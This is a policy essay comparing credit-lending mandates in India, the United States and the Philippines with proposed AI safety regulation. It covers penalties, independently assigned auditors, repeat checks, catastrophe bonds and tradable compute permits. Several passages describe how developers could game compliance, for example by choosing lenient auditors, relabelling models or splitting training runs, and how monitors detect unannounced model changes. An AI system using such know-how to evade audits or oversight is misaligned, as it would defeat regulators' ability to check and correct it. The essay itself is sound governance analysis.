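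India also had a mandate that banks could hardly meet by relabelling. Between 1977 and 1990, a bank had to open four branches in places that had none before it could open one in a place that already had a branch. An inspector can easily check whether a village has a new branch, and few banks would have opened so many without the rule. Burgess and Pande (2005), in *Do Rural Banks Matter?*, found that the rule led to more rural branches in the states that had started with the fewest banks, and that this expansion reduced rural poverty and raised output outside farming. Other rural programmes were also growing in those years, and their effects are difficult to separate completely from those of the new branches.

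### Additional mortgages in the United States

Under the Community Reinvestment Act, a neighbourhood counts as low- or moderate-income if its median family income is below 80% of the median for the surrounding metropolitan area. This cutoff is useful to researchers because families in a neighbourhood at 79% are much like those in one at 81%, but only lending in the first helps a bank's rating.

In *The Community Reinvestment Act and Mortgage Lending to Lower Income Borrowers and Neighborhoods*, Bhutta (2011) compared neighbourhoods on either side of the Act's income cutoff. He found that banks lent slightly more in the eligible neighbourhoods, mainly in large metropolitan areas. The comparison is fair, but it covers only neighbourhoods near the cutoff, and the Act could have a larger or smaller effect in much poorer ones.

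*Don't Know What You Got Till It's Gone* (Ding and Nakamura, 2017) studied neighbourhoods whose eligibility changed even though their incomes did not. A change in the official boundaries of the Philadelphia area altered the median income against which neighbourhoods were compared, so some lost their eligibility from 2014. Banks covered by the Act then made at least 10% fewer home-purchase loans in those neighbourhoods. Lenders outside the Act replaced about half of the missing loans.

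If banks had made 1,000 loans in such neighbourhoods, they would have made about 100 fewer after the neighbourhoods lost eligibility, and other lenders would have replaced 50 of those. The Act therefore led banks to make about 100 more loans but added only about 50 mortgages overall, or 5% of what the banks had been lending. A regulator that credited the Act with all 1,000 loans would overstate its effect twentyfold. The 50 borrowers who turned to other lenders may have paid more, because those lenders relied more on government-insured loans, which tend to cost borrowers more.

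These results fit reasonably well with the rise of about 5% that Agarwal and colleagues found around examination dates, although the studies measure different things. All three suggest the Act has a modest effect on mortgage lending. None of them covers farm or business loans, where banks may have responded differently.

### Bad loans and other costs

Banks can lose money on extra lending if they find it by accepting worse borrowers, as some American banks seem to have done around their examinations. But most of the evidence suggests that the Act did not help cause the 2008 financial crisis. Avery and Brevoort (2015), in *The Subprime Crisis: Is Government Housing Policy to Blame?*, compared neighbourhoods just above and below the income line and found no significant harm to loan quality. Areas that had historically relied more on banks covered by the Act had lower delinquency rates. The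 Act may have led to some bad loans and still had little to do with the crisis, in which lenders it didn't cover played a large part.

Political pressure can worsen the drawbacks of lending targets when the state owns the banks. Cole (2009), in *Fixing Market Failures or Fixing Elections?*, found that farm lending by India's state-owned banks grew 5 to 10 percentage points faster in election years, with the largest increases in closely fought districts. Private banks showed no such pattern. The election-year loans had no measurable effect on farm output, and elections also affected repayment. Private banks faced lending targets too, so state ownership seems to be the main problem. But politicians can use a farm-lending target to justify asking a state bank for more loans.

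There is no sign so far that the Philippines' 2022 law has damaged the banks. Non-performing loans fell from 3.3% to 3.1% of all loans during 2025, according to the Daily Guardian's *PH financial system remains resilient in second half of 2025*. A sudden increase in lending to high-risk farmers might have raised that share, whereas counting existing loans toward the quota would not change it.

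## Which credit-law remedies carry over to AI safety rules

India's rule on opening rural branches worked partly because an inspector could see whether a village had a new bank. Most of the credit remedies relied on things that were similarly easy to count, and AI safety has far fewer such things.

### Where the comparison fails

A farm loan can be checked against a contract and a payment, but safety is harder to verify because it consists largely of harmful things not happening, including in situations nobody has tested. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that no finite set of tests can prove a general-purpose model safe, because people can ask it a practically unlimited range of things.

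If a model passes 3,000 tests with no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 requests (a standard statistical rule divides 3 by the number of tests). That still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million requests. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but an attacker will look for requests unlike the tests.

Averages are also less useful for judging AI safety than for judging lending. If a bank mislabels one farm loan in a thousand, the other 999 still reach farmers. But a model that answers one request for help with a biological weapon may have contributed to a disaster, even if it refused 999 others. Navaie points out that a 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most AI research, yet the remaining 0.1% could contain a catastrophe.

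Brookings estimates that California's law covers about five to eight companies. Such a small group is easier to supervise, but it is too small for researchers to compare firms just above and below a threshold, as they did with neighbourhoods under the Community Reinvestment Act. That will make it harder to measure what an AI rule has achieved.

Developers also have stronger reasons of their own to avoid a disaster than banks had to lend to farmers. A company whose model caused mass deaths might not survive, and its staff could be among the victims. Developers would therefore do some safety work even without a law.

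In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) explains why these incentives may still be too weak. He cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A developer worth $500 billion could pay only about 3% of a loss that large. A company that slows down alone is also at a competitive disadvantage. Regulators struggle to correct either problem because the companies know more than they do and the technology changes faster than the rules. An official who reads a risk assessment may not realise that the most important test is missing, whereas a bank examiner can usually understand a loan file.

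### Penalties that rise with the shortfall

India can make a bank's penalty grow with its shortfall because the central bank knows the shortfall in rupees. Breaches of some AI duties can also be counted, such as the days a report is late or the promised tests a developer did not run. A legislature could charge $100,000 for each late day or missed test, with no maximum, so that the penalty always grew with the breach.

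Risk has no such unit, so proposals to charge for it rely on estimates. Friedman would make all frontier developers cover the damage from a catastrophe when the company responsible could not pay. Each would contribute according to its riskiness, which would give them a reason to watch one another. He suggests estimating riskiness from inputs such as computing power, parameter count and AI revenue. If those were the only inputs, a company could reduce its share by staying small but not by making the same model safer. Friedman also acknowledges that the scheme would do little if courts rarely found the first company liable.

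AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put up money to cover a defined AI disaster, and the developer pays them a yearly return that rises if independent assessors rate its safety practices poorly. The article estimates that five developers paying about $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million in coverage. That is at most half the $1 billion in property damage that California counts as a catastrophe.

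The incentive would also be small at first. In the earlier example, a week's delay cost a developer $19 million in revenue, so doubling a $10 million payment would cost it slightly less than a four-day delay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that insurance always works poorly for rare disasters, harms spread over many people, and cases where nobody can trace the cause. Graduated penalties therefore carry over to duties that officials can count, but not yet to catastrophic risk.

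### Caps and sub-targets

India caps the percentage of a bank's priority lending that can go through finance companies. It can use a percentage because direct loans and loans through finance companies are both measured in rupees. A percentage cap makes little sense for an AI law that lists separate duties, but the law can stop a developer from using good results in one area to make up for bad results in another.

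*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes that high-risk AI systems should have to pass on several dimensions separately, with evidence for each score. Suppose a system scores 95 for accuracy, 90 for fairness and 25 for human control. Its average is 70, so it would pass a rule requiring an average of 70 but fail one requiring at least 50 on each dimension. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead assumes that a regulator can combine its measures into one compliance score, which could allow the high accuracy score to offset the low score for human control. The main objection to separate minimums is that somebody has to choose each one, and a developer may do just enough to reach it.

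India's sub-target for small farmers worked because the Reserve Bank knew whom it wanted to reach and could define them by the land they held. An AI regulator could require a minimum amount of testing for each known danger, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This remedy should transfer fairly well, although developers would have less reason to look for dangers outside the list. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) already argues that American audit laws concentrate too heavily on catastrophic risk and neglect the more common harms that arise when organisations use AI.

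Tighter definitions can also make it harder to avoid the law altogether. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) gives seven principles for counting the computation behind a model, partly to make the count harder to game, and suggests that officials review the standards every three or six months. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the company instead of a particular model or use. A developer can relabel a model as "experimental" more easily than it can relabel itself. But a rule for large companies may miss a small laboratory with one very dangerous model.

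### Averages and performance tests

Averaging compliance over time suits lending, where a good quarter can make up for a bad one, but it does not suit catastrophic risk. A developer that protected its models properly for 51 weeks of the year would average 98%, yet a thief could still copy a model in one night of the remaining week.

Regulators would need to look at the worst week, which requires frequent checks. Brundage and colleagues mention an early tool called stampr-AI, which monitors a company's public interface for signs that the model behind it has changed. Such a tool can reveal an unannounced update, but someone would still have to test whether the new version was more dangerous.

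Officials can use performance tests, as American bank examiners do, for the parts of AI safety they can measure, but rewarding a company for the catastrophes it prevents is much harder.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) is mainly about energy use and access to AI, but it mentions one possible approach. A developer would pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems during a set period. If the deposit were $100 million and the model had a 1% chance of causing a disaster in that time, halving the chance would save the developer $500,000 on average, which would not pay for much safety research. The developer would also have a reason to hide smaller problems, since it could lose the refund by reporting one.

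Burnat and Davidson's model of an AI vendor that does only the visible minimum includes both incident reports and liability. Reports increase the vendor's safety work only to the extent that they reach the regulator in a usable form, so a reporting duty with a narrow definition of "incident" adds little. Liability for the harm itself helps even when the vendor controls the evidence about its own practices. But Burnat and Davidson treat this as an idealised case, because under EU product liability rules the injured person still has to prove the product was defective and caused the damage.

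### Auditors whom the developer does not choose

Independent assignment of auditors, which comes from pollution control in Gujarat rather than credit law, carries over to AI safety rules better than the other remedies. It requires findings that a second team can check and a regulator that acts on them. Some AI tests meet the first condition.

Kalkar and colleagues have the most detailed proposal for doing this with AI. Companies would have to pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would assign and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would submit plans as bids, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that were good enough. A company could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement.

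Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. An evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding documents. Kalkar and colleagues compare the present system to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank whose mortgage securities didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

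Most of the institutions in this plan do not exist yet. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, and they do not recommend a payment model because there is so little evidence on the alternatives. Repeat checks would also be new to many researchers. In a small pilot study, Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. None cited an outside replication, audit or adversarial test of its main claim.

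In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their organisations with access similar to an employee's. This could let evaluators see much more than they do now, but Kalkar and colleagues worry that the evaluators will depend on the company's goodwill. A state could assign the evaluators itself and require the company to give them that level of access.

### A developer chooses between two audits

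Suppose a developer has a weakness in its safeguards that breaches its own safety framework. A thorough audit would cost $5 million and find the weakness, and fixing it would cost another $15 million. A minimal audit would cost $1 million and leave the weakness in place. If the weakness later came to light, the developer would pay a $3 million fine and lose $37 million in business. These figures are invented.

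The minimal audit has an expected cost of

1 + p × L

in millions of dollars, where p is the chance of exposure and L is the loss if that happens. It is cheaper than the thorough audit whenever p × L is less than 19.

When the developer chooses a lenient auditor, the chance of exposure is 5%. The state could make three changes:

- It could assign the auditor. The developer could still hand over as little as the law allowed, but the auditor would now have a 40% chance of finding and reporting the weakness.
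- It could order repeat checks of 20% of audits. These always find the weakness if the auditor missed or ignored it.
- It could raise the fine from $3 million to $33 million, which raises L from 40 to 70.

| Change (all figures invented) | Chance of exposure | Loss if exposed ($ million) | Expected cost of minimal audit ($ million) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 40 | 3.0 | Minimal |
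| Higher fine | 5% | 70 | 4.5 | Minimal |
| Repeat checks | 24% | 40 | 10.6 | Minimal |
| Repeat checks and higher fine | 24% | 70 | 17.8 | Minimal |
| Assigned auditor | 40% | 40 | 17.0 | Minimal |
| Assigned auditor and repeat checks | 52% | 40 | 21.8 | Thorough |
| Assigned auditor and higher fine | 40% | 70 | 29.0 | Thorough |
| All three | 52% | 70 | 37.4 | Thorough |

No single change is enough, short of raising the fine above $343 million. The fine would have to be that large because a developer that picks its own auditor is so unlikely to be exposed. With an assigned auditor and repeat checks, the original $3 million fine is enough, because the developer then has good reason to fear losing business.

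The result also depends on how clearly the developer writes its framework. Suppose vague wording let the developer explain away half the findings without paying a fine or losing customers. The minimal audit would then cost only $11.4 million on average, even with an assigned auditor and repeat checks, and the developer would choose it again.

Penalties and audits reinforce each other in Burnat and Davidson's model too. In their worked example, the amount of independent audit exposure needed to eliminate the harm is 0.60/λF − 0.18, where λF is the scale of penalties. Doubling the penalty scale from 1 to 2 reduces it from 0.42 to 0.12. They regard audit rights as the strongest single remedy in the model, but warn that an audit can become proxy compliance if the auditor lacks independence or access. Their model has one vendor and no reputation that builds up over time, so a legislature can't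 use it to decide how large a fine to set.

### Could developers trade safety duties?

Letting developers trade their duties to test models, protect them or report incidents would defeat the purpose of those duties, because one developer's work does not make another's model safer. Trading makes more sense for a resource that developers all use, such as computing power. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a cap on the total computation for high-stakes training runs, with permits that developers can buy and sell. Independent evaluators would judge each developer's safeguards, and a developer with weak safeguards would need more permits for the same run.

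Suppose a training run uses 100 units of computation and a permit costs $1 million. A developer with a risk multiplier of 0.8 needs 80 permits, while one with a multiplier of 1.5 needs 150. Better safeguards that lowered the second developer's multiplier to 0.8 would save it $70 million, far more than avoiding a state fine would. But a lenient evaluation that lowered the multiplier by the same amount would also save it $70 million, so the scheme would make it even more important that developers did not choose their evaluators.

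The multipliers could also weaken the cap, much as the Philippines' tenfold weight can reduce the farm lending a bank needs. If the regulator issues 1,000 permits, developers can use 667 units of computation when every multiplier is 1.5, but 1,250 when every multiplier is 0.8. The extra computation is reasonable if the safeguards are better, but if evaluators have merely become more generous, the industry trains larger models with no improvement in safety.

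Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split their training runs to stay below the threshold. A fixed cap on computation would also become less strict as developers learned to do more with the same amount. Bornstein and Bedi cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which responded to limits on its chip access by building competitive models at a fraction of the usual cost. With only a few buyers, a rich developer could also buy permits mainly to keep them from its rivals.

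*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a broader scheme, Larsen and colleagues' "Plan A", in which countries would cap their total production of robots and computing power and auction tradable permits. Like Christoph's proposal, Plan A could limit how much AI the world builds, but a company with enough permits would still need rules about how to build AI safely.

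### Detailed rules or flexible standards

Legislators adapting any of these remedies must decide how much detail to put in the law. A rule might require 200 hours of testing by outside biologists, while a standard might require testing that is reasonable for the risk. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses the legal scholar Louis Kaplow's account, in which rules take more work to write because officials must decide their content in advance, and standards take more work to apply because somebody must decide what they mean in each case.

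A central bank that has to classify huge numbers of loans has a good reason to write detailed rules, but an AI regulator with eight companies has much less reason if the rules will be out of date within a year. Suppose a detailed rule costs $10 million to write and $100,000 to apply to each case, while a general standard costs $1 million to write and $1 million to apply. With eight developers and one case each per year, the standard costs $9 million in its first year and the rule $10.8 million. If both last for two years, the rule is cheaper, at $11.6 million against $17 million.

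AI rules can become outdated quickly. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that nearly every major law or draft assumed that progress came mainly from larger pretraining runs, the first and usually longest stage of training. Brundage and colleagues also note that reinforcement learning and the computing power a model uses while it answers are becoming more important. California's threshold includes computing power used for reinforcement learning but not for answering, so a developer could make its product much more capable without increasing the total that counts toward the threshold.

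*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on AI regulation in the United Kingdom, favours broad principles that companies must meet in their own way, with a regulator that can adapt the requirements. But this flexibility lets a firm decide what "reasonable" means until someone with enough expertise challenges it.

Legislators can choose between detailed rules and flexible standards for each duty. Detailed rules suit deadlines, the disclosure of every test run and the assignment of auditors, because these are easy to define and unlikely to go out of date soon. The choice of tests and danger thresholds needs more flexibility, but a regulator should be able to reject a weak plan. Otherwise, developers could set their own requirements, as if banks could set their own lending quotas.

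### The cost of stricter duties

Critics of AI regulation worry that safety duties already cost too much, or soon will. *From Turing to Tomorrow* takes seriously the argument that burdensome rules could slow economic growth, and that companies might leave a market as small as the United Kingdom's rather than comply. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies have sometimes released new models late in those markets, or not at all. Regulation is one possible reason, but there may also be commercial or technical ones.

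Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would avoid overregulation in the short term while building the government's ability to act later. Ball (2025) prefers a voluntary system that would protect developers with a private safety certificate from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Connecticut began a small voluntary programme in May 2026, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The state can approve up to five organisations to assess AI systems, and a company that passes can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit. A voluntary system forces no costs on anyone, but the developers with the most to hide may be the least likely to join.

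The burden depends heavily on a company's size. In the invented example, a thorough audit and repair cost $20 million, which is 4% of revenue for a developer at California's $500 million threshold but 0.1% for one with $20 billion. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a basic audit might lead small start-ups to abandon products. The FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, would require assessments of very large developers every six months, which would raise their costs but not those of start-ups.

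Safety spending can in theory be too high, even in a model that supports strong audits. Burnat and Davidson's example assumes that safety work is cheap enough for eliminating the harm to be worthwhile. If it cost four times as much, the best outcome for society in their model would leave a 35% chance of harm, because reducing the risk further would cost more than it saved. But their model represents harm as a single event of fixed size, and a society might reasonably pay much more to avoid an irreversible catastrophe.

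Critics should also distinguish the cost of proving compliance from the cost of becoming safer. In the audit example, stricter enforcement raises the developer's direct spending from $1 million to $20 million, but $15 million of that goes to fixing the weakness, and the audit itself costs $4 million more. A legislature could reduce the audit cost by letting one good audit count in every state, without making it cheaper for the developer to leave the weakness alone.
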